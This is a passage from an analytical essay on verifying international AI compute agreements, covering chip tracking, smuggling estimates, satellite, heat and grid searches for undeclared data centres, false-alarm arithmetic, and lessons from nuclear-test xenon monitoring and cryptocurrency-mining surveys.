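Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings. A building is evidence of computing only if it looks like a data centre, but someone has to make and supply the chips, even if they are spread across many sites.

In the full tracking system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would follow each new chip through fabrication, testing and packaging until it was installed in a monitored facility. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. Six of the eight treaty proposals they compare would track chip production, but only three include factory inspections.

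Their main argument for this approach is that it doesn't depend on the size of the hidden facility. A small data centre is harder to see than a large one, but a chip's serial number is just as easy to check in either. A low threshold still makes enforcement harder, because stealing a few hundred chips in transit is easier than stealing 100,000. But it doesn't make the method fail, whereas satellite images eventually stop working as the threshold falls.

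Tracking every new chip would also limit the search for hidden chips to the fixed number sold before tracking began. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so these older chips can quickly become a small share of the total. If the total grew from 20 million to 200 million H100-equivalents, a missing million would fall from 5 per cent of it to 0.5 per cent.

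How reassuring this is depends on the rule's purpose. If two states want to be sure that neither can overtake the other, the percentage of chips unaccounted for matters. If they want to prevent anyone from training a model above a fixed size, a million old chips are as dangerous as before, and better algorithms may make them more dangerous.

### Old chips, resold chips and chips from other factories

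Epoch AI tracks chip purchases only from the start of 2022, or 2023 for Google's TPUs, and covers only Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Chips that are older or from other makers are missing from both sides of the balance, so they can't appear as a discrepancy. Most of these chips are weak by current standards and matter less each year, but some are still useful, such as the A100s Nvidia sold in its first two years of producing them.

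Resale is a bigger problem, because sales records usually end with the first buyer. Comparing the chips a single company has acquired with the chips it holds can catch it. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it, and some may have been in storage or on their way to a customer. The gap was 37 per cent of imports, far more than counting errors are likely to explain, and it gave investigators a company to question.

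Epoch estimated smuggling to China by two other methods, because no such balance exists for the whole market. The first started with court cases and press reports of diverted chips, then allowed for undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each handled. The two estimates were 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The combined estimate was 660,000, about 3 per cent of the world stock, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

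The agreement between the two estimates gives some confidence in them, but both depend on guesses about what investigators missed. For the first, Epoch assumed that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, likewise warned that its findings from six months of public records "almost certainly understate" the true volume. In a balance of chips sold against chips declared, more than half a million may already be credited to buyers who no longer have them.

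Production outside the tracked supply chain is a smaller gap for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build today. A more realistic worry is a known factory whose government keeps inspectors out or understates its output. China is the obvious case, because Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese factories can make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Those chips still have to be counted, because 1 per cent of a much larger total is a lot of computing.

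ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* combines these uncertainties in an estimate for China as a whole. It adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The rented chips should be left out when checking China's declaration, since their foreign owners would declare them. But if China declared 1.8 million, an outsider relying on this estimate would have no grounds for calling the declaration false.

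### How complete could the count become?

The most ambitious proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both sides can inspect. The group calls it "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Blogger Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Alexander wrote a small part of the scenario, so he isn't an independent judge of it. He explains the estimate by saying that most chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and that customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. Both governments would control new chips by ordering factories to supply only licensed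 customers and letting each other's auditors check.

The group estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80 per cent range, so the group sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan well. The group acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

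These are percentages of the world's chips, and the same number of chips is a larger share of one country's stock. If China has about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, hiding 1.4 per cent of the world total would mean hiding about a seventh of its own. Alexander writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips under inspection, but that doesn't follow from the group's range.

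In the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or 0.25 per cent of the world's roughly 200 million. The 500,000 figure is near the low end of the range of 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group argues that the project would progress slowly with so little computing power, and Alexander reports an estimate of more than a decade before it could give its owner a decisive advantage. The argument depends on keeping better algorithms away from the covert project, since these would let it do more with the same chips. This is one reason the plan favours progress through more computing power over new algorithms.

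Smuggling offers a rough check on these numbers. Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is 3 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, twice the loss estimated in Plan A. If governments signed the deal with today's stock, they would have to recover at least half of the smuggled chips to reach 98.5 per cent, even if no others were missing. By 2029 the same chips would be only 0.33 per cent of the scenario's 200 million. The 98.5 per cent estimate is therefore plausible if the stock grows as fast as the scenario assumes and tracking begins well before the deal, but much less plausible for an agreement that relies on today's sales records.

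Even with a balance that good, inspectors would know how much computing capacity was missing but not where it was. If the 500,000 missing H100-equivalents were as efficient as the chips projected for Google's Omaha site in 2028, their computing equipment would draw about 220 MW.

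## Searching for facilities that nobody declared

Inspectors looking for 220 MW of missing computing equipment have no declared address to start from and no meter to read. The equipment could be in one very large building or in 22 buildings of 10 MW each. Analysts therefore list every site that might hold it, strike out those that owners have declared, rank the rest and send inspectors to the highest-ranked sites.

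### Building the list

An early survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), already covered most of the evidence for such a list. It described ten methods, five of which a government could use without the suspected country's permission: remote sensing (satellite and aerial images, including heat images), electricity data, customs records, financial records and whistleblowers.

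Analysts can recognise an unknown site by the same cooling equipment, backup generators and substations that help them measure a known one. If published images don't show where a site is, staff at Epoch AI use AI tools to search permits and other documents for an address. 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters* points out that state and local laws differ, so not all construction records are public. Epoch had mapped 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but many owners of very large data centres advertise them, so this figure doesn't measure how often Epoch finds hidden sites.

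Customs records let an analyst apply the baseline to a whole region. Wasil and colleagues would treat a sudden rise in a region's AI chip imports, far beyond what its declared facilities needed, as a sign of a violation. Supplier records could narrow the search from a region to an address, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' public statements and private documents for this. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) had already proposed monitoring purchases of data-centre equipment.

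The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes combining scattered records, as anti-money-laundering (AML) investigators do. Its author's acquaintances in Ukraine built a tool that connects AI models to the government's procurement website to estimate the country's computing capacity. Public tenders would miss private companies' purchases, so an inspectorate would also need commercial records.

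Tips from insiders can lead inspectors directly to an undeclared facility. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and it awarded $83 million in a case against Merrill Lynch over misuse of customers' money. A state hiding a data centre could stop the staff from contacting inspectors, so the same paper suggests regular interviews with employees. Small sites produce fewer tips because they have fewer employees.

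Removing declared sites from the list of candidates is easy to get wrong. Coordinates in regulatory filings sometimes mark the middle of a plot or an access road instead of the building. Definitions of a site also differ. Epoch AI's *data centers* generally counts buildings with a shared owner or operator as one data centre if they are less than about 10 km apart. An analyst who removed everything within 10 km of a declared address would exempt 314 square kilometres from the search. She needs the outline of each declared building so that a new one next door stays on the list.

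### How many alarms are real

Suppose a program examines images of the candidate sites and raises an alarm whenever one looks like an AI data centre. The share of its alarms that are real is:

share of real alarms = s·h ÷ (s·h + f·(1 − c)·N)

Here h is the number of hidden sites, and s is the detection rate, the share of hidden sites that set off an alarm. N is the number of harmless look-alikes, and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of look-alikes that set off an alarm. The register's coverage, c, is the share of look-alikes that their owners have declared. The analyst can rule out these declared sites.

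This example uses illustrative inputs, since nobody has measured them. It assumes 2 hidden sites among 1,300 harmless look-alikes, with the 1,300 close to the top of Pilz and Heim's range for data centres above 10 MW. It also assumes that the program detects 90 per cent of hidden sites and raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of harmless ones. With no register, the analyst should expect 1.8 real alarms and 65 false ones, so about 3 per cent of alarms are real. A register covering 95 per cent of the look-alikes would cut the false alarms to about 3 and raise the real share to about 36 per cent.

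| Look-alikes on the register | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65 | 3% |
| 35% | 42 | 4% |
| 50% | 33 | 5% |
| 80% | 13 | 12% |
| 95% | 3 | 36% |
| 99% | Fewer than 1 | 73% |

A half-complete register barely raises the share of alarms that are real. The consultants estimate that the EU's first reporting round reached 35 per cent coverage, and at that level 24 out of 25 alarms would still be false. Most of the gain comes from the last few per cent of coverage, when the analyst is tracking down innocent owners who haven't filled in the form.

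The difference matters because countries limit how often foreigners may inspect them. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors would take almost four years to visit the 67 sites that set off alarms when there is no register, but less than four months to visit the five that remain when the register has 95 per cent coverage.

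Inspectors could also use a good register instead of the program. At 95 per cent coverage, only 65 harmless look-alikes are undeclared. Visiting all of these and the two hidden sites would take 67 inspections, the same number as following up every alarm without a register. It would also find any hidden site that the program would miss. At a detection rate of 90 per cent, the program has a 19 per cent chance of missing at least one of the two.

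Analysts can also use the formula to rank sites when they have several kinds of evidence. An alarm from this program multiplies the odds that a site is a hidden computing facility by s ÷ f, which is 18 here. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same quality would multiply them by 18 again. Without a register, a site with one alarm has about a 3 per cent chance of being a hidden facility, and the second piece of evidence would raise that to about 33 per cent.

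All of this assumes that no hidden site is on the register. If a violator had declared one of the two as a refrigerated warehouse, the analyst would rule it out.

### Clymer's classifier

Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) is a program that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data centre above 10 MW in the available sample. It missed four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, one of which was a small university cluster.

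Those four were the only sites below 10 MW in the sample. A program that found half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that small sites are undetectable. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program could begin to fail anywhere in that range.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of larger sites in the sample, so the perfect score is hard to judge. If there were 20, for example, a program that detects 86 per cent of such sites would still find all of them one time in twenty. They also don't give a false-alarm rate, so nobody can calculate what share of the program's alarms would be real in an actual search.

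To measure a false-alarm rate, researchers need examples of harmless buildings that are hard to tell apart from the target. *Signal from Space* (2026), a study of how to find schools in Lesotho in satellite images, took its negative examples from hospitals, commercial buildings and car parks in built-up areas rather than from fields and lakes, which would have been too easy to tell apart from schools. Its test set had 129 images. For data centres, a register of harmless industrial sites could supply labelled examples of this kind. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent, a program would have to classify about 60 of these sites without a false alarm. Showing that the rate is below 0.25 per cent would take about 1,200.

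### How small can a site be?

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how detection changes as a hidden facility shrinks. They assumed about 1 kW per H100-equivalent. The table below adds a FLOP column, which shows how much computation a facility of each size could do in 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | FLOP in 90 days | Typical cooling equipment | Harmless sites that look or draw power alike | Detectable if nobody conceals it |
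| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 × 10^26 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, large cryptocurrency mines | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 × 10^25 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital campuses | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 × 10^24 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | Much less often |
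| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3 × 10^23 | A few ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings | No |

How small a facility can be and still be identified in images depends mainly on its cooling equipment. A 10 MW facility needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but usually has cooling towers or large chillers, which operators find economic only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

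This clue is weaker than the percentages make it look. The United States has almost 6 million commercial buildings, nearly all of them below 18,500 square metres, and 3 per cent of those is well over 100,000 buildings. Most of these probably have smaller rooftop units, but an analyst would have to check. A large site may also lack the clue. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, have no obvious fans outside.

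Operators of 1 MW facilities typically use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad. Hospitals and supermarkets have them too. At 0.1 MW, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. Its outdoor units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but this doesn't help much when the cooling equipment looks the same as that on ordinary buildings.

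Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis by Clymer. More effort might reveal smaller facilities, and intelligence agencies may already have better methods. In saying "mostly", they also assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the facility. If a state does try, they can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

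The limit is in effect a limit on power, so it becomes less useful as chips improve. At the efficiency that Epoch projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, 10 MW of computing equipment would provide about 23,000 H100-equivalents. Even 1,000 H100-equivalents could pass the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, and images alone aren't enough to enforce a limit that low.

### Searching by heat

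Wasil and colleagues considered infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because the heat from thousands of chips is hard to mask. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling run continuously. Later work suggests that heat is more useful for checking a building already under suspicion than for finding one.

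The Landsat 8 satellite provides free thermal images of the whole world, and Friedland (2025) has begun exploring whether they can show the temperature of data centres. Their resolution is only 100 metres, so a building of 2,000 square metres would cover a fifth of one pixel. The same building would cover about 160 pixels at HotSat-2's resolution of 3.5 metres, but analysts would usually have to know where to point that satellite.

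Heat doesn't reveal what the computers are for, either. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* shows an image from SatVu's first satellite in which a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas, stands out by its heat, and *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* also describes a mine. An AI data centre of the same size would give off about as much heat.

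In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) concluded that satellites would be unlikely to detect the heat from 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, except in shallow, calm water. They doubt many states would choose this route, because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. They think a state would more likely hide a data centre underground or inside an ordinary industrial building.

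### Catching a site while it is under construction

Teague and colleagues found that an underwater site would be easiest to detect during construction and maintenance. Few shipyards can build suitable pressure vessels, and the world has only about 60 cable-laying ships, most of which analysts can track. Construction on land gives analysts less of an advantage because ordinary contractors can do the work, but a large building site is still visible for months. Epoch AI uses images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites to detect land clearing and new buildings. The images are low-resolution, but they are free and cover nearly all land every few days.

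Analysts could then compare new construction with planning records. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) does this for ordinary buildings in India, linking changes between two satellite images to planning status. To find data centres, analysts would first look for large new buildings with no permit or declaration, then check those for a substation and cooling equipment.

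If every new chip were tracked, inspectors would have to search for undeclared facilities only once, when the agreement starts. Some of the hidden buildings would already be finished by then, which may make the search harder. But the archive of Sentinel-2 satellite images goes back to 2015, so an analyst could look up when a suspicious building appeared and what else was under construction around it.

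Underground work leaves fewer traces in images, though excavated soil and traffic can still show. Scher and Thiergart note that geophysical methods for detecting underground construction are already in use. Seismic sensors can also pick up vibration from fans and compressors, but only if they are near the site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, not to search a country.

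### Finding a steady load on the grid

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than at night, but a busy data centre draws nearly the same power around the clock. An analyst with a utility's customer records can therefore look for large, flat loads. The utility would notice a new customer drawing 10 MW, but it may have many other customers with similar loads. Aluminium smelters run continuously because the metal would otherwise solidify in the pots. Chip factories can't easily interrupt production, and paper mills and chemical plants often run day and night. Hospitals never close, and a large hospital or university campus can draw several megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match because they are also buildings full of processors running at full load.

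Regional electricity totals are less useful than customer records. Wasil and colleagues mention economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected that the growth figures were exaggerated. An inspectorate could similarly compare a region's electricity demand with its declared loads. But a hidden 220 MW load would be only 1.1 per cent of demand in a region that averages 20 GW, and a cold month could explain a difference that small.

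They also hoped to estimate a site's total FLOP from energy data, but Kimpson and colleagues have since shown how imprecise that conversion is, so the records are better for deciding which buildings to visit. A fast enough meter might distinguish a large training run from a smelter or a hospital by its once-a-second swings in power draw, though so far only simulations support this.

An operator can keep its load out of the utility's records by generating its own power. Wasil and colleagues list another way to evade energy monitoring, which is to place the data centre at a power station. Koopmanschap and Barten expect off-grid supply to look less suspicious if governments encourage data centres to bring their own generators. On-site generators are visible, as the turbines at Colossus were, but a data centre next to a working power station would hardly stand out.

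Grid records are still useful alongside images. They may reveal a disguised building that draws a suspicious amount of power, while images may reveal suspicious cooling at a building that generates its own. If each method detected 90 per cent of hidden sites and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless ones, raising an alarm only when both methods flagged a site would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.25 per cent. About a third of the alarms would then be real, even without a register, although the detection rate would fall to 81 per cent.

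That calculation requires the two methods to make independent mistakes, as Koopmanschap and Barten assume. The mistakes probably aren't independent in the hardest cases. Both methods will often flag a cryptocurrency mine, because it has both the cooling and the flat load. They will often flag an ordinary cloud data centre too, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish one from an AI data centre. For these look-alikes, a declaration is more useful than a second sensor.

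### Should harmless loads go on the register?

A register limited to AI would leave most of the look-alikes in the search. If 200 of the 1,300 in the example were declared AI sites, the register would cover only 15 per cent of them, and the share of alarms that are real would stay at about 3 per cent. If the register included every data centre, and these made up half of the look-alikes, the share would rise to 5 per cent. The register would also have to include other large steady loads to cover 95 per cent of the look-alikes, which would raise the share to 36 per cent.

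Underwater sites are an extreme example. Transformers on the seabed would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, like those of wind farms, offshore platforms and pumping stations, so an analyst could learn very little from a recording without a list of these harmless installations. Teague and colleagues write that an analyst who detected the hum would have to rely partly on the absence of any declared installation at that position.

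However, the War on the Rocks commentary *When the world's at stake* argues that every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. A chip factory's detailed load curve might reveal its output to competitors, and a list of large loads at military bases would help an enemy choose targets. The declaration for a non-AI site could therefore be much shorter than the one for a cluster, giving only the site's location, owner, type of business and maximum power. Governments could disclose military sites to the inspectorate in confidence, or accept that they stay on the list of candidates.

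On balance, non-AI sites above about 5 to 10 MW should be declared. They are few enough for a government to list, and utilities already know who they are. The reported American registry of loads above 50 MW would be a start. An inspector can check most of the entries from outside, for example by seeing shiploads of alumina arrive at a smelter or ambulances at a hospital. Cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres deserve priority because they are the most likely to raise suspicion and the hardest to tell apart from AI sites without going inside.

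The case is much weaker for loads of 0.1 MW. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are up to 30,000 data centres above that size, a count that excludes millions of shops, offices and telephone exchanges. With 30,000 look-alikes and the same error rates as before, even 95 per cent coverage would leave 75 false alarms, and only about 2 per cent of all alarms would be real. An agreement with a threshold of 16 or 100 H100s would have to rely on tracking the chips and on people who know where they went.

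## Two tested cases: test-ban xenon monitoring and cryptocurrency mining

No authority has run a register of AI clusters for long enough to learn how well the subtraction works, but two other kinds of monitoring have a track record. Scientists who watch for secret nuclear tests try to subtract the radioactive xenon released by medical isotope plants from their measurements, and governments and utilities use electricity data to look for unregistered cryptocurrency miners.

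### Why a medical plant can look like a nuclear test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force, but its International Monitoring System already operates. Seismometers can locate an underground explosion, but their data may not show whether it was nuclear, because a large conventional blast also shakes the ground. Radioactive xenon can provide that evidence. Rock traps most of the products of a well-contained test, but xenon can seep out because it hardly reacts with anything.

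Hospitals are an indirect source of the same gas. They use technetium-99m as a tracer in 30 to 40 million procedures a year (Eslinger, Bowyer and colleagues, 2016, *International Challenge to Predict the Impact of Radioxenon Releases*). To make the tracer, producers irradiate uranium in a reactor, usually for five to seven days, then dissolve the uranium to extract the molybdenum that decays into technetium. Dissolving the uranium also frees xenon, which usually leaves through the plant's stack.

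Analysts can often recognise xenon from a nuclear power station by comparing four forms of the gas, with half-lives from 9 hours to 12 days. Fuel stays in a power reactor for more than a year, so the longer-lived forms build up. Uranium for medical isotopes spends only days in the reactor, so its xenon has a mix similar to that from a nuclear explosion, as Hoffman and Berg (2018) explain in *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution to the global xenon*. *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* (2020) notes that the two mixes can be indistinguishable, and examines argon-37 as a second gas to look for.

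The major medical isotope producers together emit about ten times as much radioactive xenon as all the world's nuclear power plants, according to *STAX Project* (Auer, Hellman and Rizescu, 2021). A well-contained nuclear test may leak no more xenon than one of these producers emits. This background can hide a test or set off a false alarm, so analysts need to know how much of it to expect at each station.

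### What the producers share

The declaration here is a record of stack emissions. Producers already monitor their emissions to comply with safety rules, but their instruments may not distinguish the four forms of xenon well. *High Resolution stack data from fission based Mo-99 production* (2019) reports that the STAX project (Source Term Analysis of Xenon) therefore installed more precise detectors at two large producers, the Institute for Radioelements (IRE) in Belgium and ANSTO in Australia. The data go to a central repository, which shares them with users.

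*Stack data processing pipeline*, by Auer, Hellman and colleagues, describes a system in which an operator can protect some of its information by sending only the amount of xenon released and keeping the detector's raw spectra. Access is limited to approved users. *Radioxenon emissions from nuclear power plants and medical isotope production facilities*, by Friese, Petts and colleagues, reports that the project has also collected data from two nuclear power plants.

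Researchers can check at least some of these records from outside. *Source Term Estimates of Radioxenon Released from the BaTek Medical Isotope Production* (Eslinger, Cameron and colleagues, 2015) compared the release reported by an Indonesian producer with two estimates based on air samples. All three agreed within 10 per cent. This is a good result, but it covers only one plant, and the producer had no apparent reason to misreport.

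### Subtracting xenon after it has travelled

The monitoring station may be hundreds or thousands of kilometres from the stack, so an analyst can't subtract the declared release directly. She needs an atmospheric transport model, a program that uses weather data to follow simulated particles through the air. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the amount each plant released in each period, for example every 15 minutes.
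2. Use the model to calculate how much the air dilutes each release before it reaches the station.
3. Allow for radioactive decay on the way. Half of the xenon-133, the form that stations detect most often, is gone after 5.2 days.
4. Add up the contributions that arrive while the station is collecting its sample, usually over 12 or 24 hours.

expected concentration = sum of (release × dilution factor × fraction not yet decayed) over all plants and periods

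Subtracting this from the measured concentration leaves the residual.

Small errors in the wind data can cause large errors in the predicted concentration because a plume has sharp edges. If the model places the plume slightly too far north, it may predict a high concentration at a station that the real plume missed. Eslinger, Bowyer and colleagues therefore suggest a less demanding alternative, checking whether the expected background rises at the same time as the measured peak. If it does, a medical plant could be the cause even if the two concentrations differ.

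To test the full calculation, the organisers gave modellers IRE's stack data for about a month in 2013 and asked them to predict xenon levels at Schauinsland, a German station 376 km away. Thirteen participants submitted 26 sets of predictions. The average of four sets came within about 40 per cent of the largest measured values. This probably overstates the models' accuracy, because the organisers chose the four by comparing combinations of models with the measurements.

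Small concentrations were harder to predict, probably in large part because of sources other than IRE. One participant who included average releases from other nuclear facilities matched the low values much better. Even the Canadian plant at Chalk River, across the Atlantic, could have influenced 18 of the 30 samples.

### More detail or a longer list?

*Third international challenge to model the medium- to long-range transport of radioxenon* (Maurer, Galmarini and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger test, held in 2019, of how much analysts gain from a producer's detailed records. Modellers at 14 organisations used daily stack data from IRE and Chalk River to make predictions for four stations in Europe and North America, covering up to six months of 2014. The organisers compared these with predictions based on the two plants' published yearly averages.

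Across all samples, the daily data did not improve the statistical scores, but in samples where the two plants supplied at least half of the xenon, the data improved them by roughly 10 per cent. Adding rough estimates for all the other known sources raised the scores by 18 per cent over modelling the two large plants alone. Maurer and colleagues conclude that, while other sources remain poorly known, an analyst gains more from knowing a large source's location and average release than from knowing its exact daily pattern.

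Detailed data can still be decisive for a single sample. The table shows four samples from Charlottesville, Virginia, in millibecquerels per cubic metre (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). The researchers chose samples linked to unusually high or low emissions from Chalk River, so these are not typical. Both predictions also include estimates for other sources.

| Sample, 2014 | Measured | Expected from yearly average | Expected from daily stack data | Residual with daily data |
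| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 June | 5.63 | 3.71 | 4.95 | 0.68 |
| 2 August | 18.51 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 14.50 |
| 1 October | 4.80 | 3.28 | 7.52 | −2.72 |
| 2 November | 0.53 | 21.06 | 1.24 | −0.71 |

In November, the prediction based on the plant's yearly average release was about 40 times the measured concentration, because the plant was releasing so little that day. Using the daily record removed nearly all of that error. But in August most of the xenon remained unexplained even with the daily record, and in October the prediction was too high. A hidden source can't make the measured concentration lower than predicted, so an overprediction suggests a problem with the model or the declared releases.

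The August residual didn't come from a nuclear test, since no country is known to have carried one out in 2014. Missing sources and errors in the modelled wind are more likely causes. Such errors were worse at Stockholm, where predictions and measurements had a correlation of only 0.22 (a perfect match would be 1), compared with 0.68 at Charlottesville. Both figures are for averages of several models. The best combination of models raised Stockholm's correlation only to 0.27.

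Distance is part of the problem. Maurer and colleagues cite a French study in which stack data clearly helped 250 km from the Belgian plant but made no difference at 1,000 to 1,500 km. However, Kalinowski, Auer and colleagues found that more frequent readings reduced the bias of predictions at Stockholm, 1,305 km away, and somewhat improved the correlation. *Using STAX data to predict IMS radioxenon concentrations* (Eslinger, Bowyer and colleagues, 2022) argues that the models are now good enough for analysts to predict the civilian contribution routinely. That seems reasonable for explaining likely false alarms, but whatever remains after subtracting the prediction isn't necessarily suspicious.

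The background also changes when a producer stops. Hoffman and Berg found higher xenon levels at European stations during shutdowns at Chalk River, probably because IRE was producing more to compensate. In the two months of stack data they compared, IRE's emissions were about 10 per cent higher in the month without Canadian production. An analyst who removed Chalk River from the baseline but left the other producers' emissions unchanged would have found an unexplained increase in Europe.

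Analysts faced the same problem after a real test, North Korea's third, in February 2013. *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test* uses 57 xenon observations from that April to work out where the gas came from. According to the study, the civilian share of an individual sample is difficult to estimate, especially if analysts don't know all the civilian sources in the region.

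### Notifying large blasts

The test-ban treaty also provides for states to declare large chemical explosions, a harmless activity that could look like a nuclear test in seismic data. Under its protocol, states would voluntarily notify the treaty organisation, in advance if possible, of any chemical explosion that uses at least 300 tonnes of TNT-equivalent explosive in a single detonation. The notice should give the location, time and purpose of the blast, the quantity and type of explosive, and the layout of the charges.

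This gives the analyst a specific prediction to test. If a mine declares a blast for noon on Tuesday, a seismic signal from that place and time, of about the expected strength, probably came from the blast. Under the protocol, states are also asked to report each year on their other uses of explosives on this scale, such as where and how often mines set off large blasts. States may invite inspectors to these sites. Explosions of known size and location can also help calibrate the seismic stations.

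The threshold of 300 tonnes, or 0.3 kilotons, leaves some room for confusion because a small nuclear test could resemble a blast that nobody had to report. American intelligence put North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, at less than one kiloton. Mines also commonly fire large blasts as a rapid series of smaller charges. Such a series may not count as a single explosion under the protocol, although it often leaves a recognisable seismic pattern.

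A notice doesn't prove that the explosion was chemical, but an analyst who remained suspicious could look downwind for radioactive xenon, which a chemical explosion doesn't release. An AI inspectorate could treat declared training runs the same way, first checking that the dates match and then looking for a second signature.

### Counting miners without a register

Cryptocurrency miners run computers that compete to solve numerical puzzles and earn coins for the winning answers. The EIA, the American energy statistics agency, tried to count the country's miners without a register to start from. In *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), the agency identified 137 mining facilities from company accounts, trade publications, news reports, internet searches and miners' replies to letters from members of Congress. It could estimate the maximum power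 use of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW. It had both a location and a capacity for only 52.

The 101 sites averaged about 102 MW each, close to the size of the 130 MW AI building in earlier examples. Yet more than a quarter of the known sites had no usable power figure. The agency said miners are difficult to track because their operations range from single workstations to very large data centres, they often move in search of cheaper electricity, and many don't disclose their power use.

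The EIA also made a top-down estimate. Researchers at Cambridge estimate the Bitcoin network's electricity use from public data on its total computing speed and assumptions about the efficiency of the machines. The EIA assumed that 38 per cent of Bitcoin mining took place in the United States, which gave US electricity use of 25 to 91 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023. From its list of sites, it calculated about 70 TWh a year, assuming that miners used 80 per cent of their capacity.

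The two results are compatible, but they provide little information about how much mining the list missed. The Cambridge group's central estimate for the world was 120 TWh, and 38 per cent of that is 46 TWh. Subtracting the 70 TWh of known mining leaves a residual of minus 24 TWh. With the upper estimate of 91 TWh, the residual would be plus 21 TWh, or 2.4 GW of continuous power, enough for about 1.8 million H100s. Even the sign of the residual depends on assumptions about how efficient the machines are and how often they run.

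At a few sites the EIA had a much better baseline. It already collected generation data from nearly every American power plant, and it knew of five small plants where miners had set up. The plants' combined output rose sharply from 2021, and they used a larger share of it on site. Because the agency had years of records from before the miners arrived, it could see the change without knowing what machines the miners used.

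### How the emergency survey ended

The EIA planned a compulsory monthly survey from February to July 2024 to replace these estimates with miners' own figures. It obtained emergency permission, which let it skip the usual public consultation, and sent the survey to 82 mining companies (Rowe, 2024, *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*). The first answers were due on 23 February.

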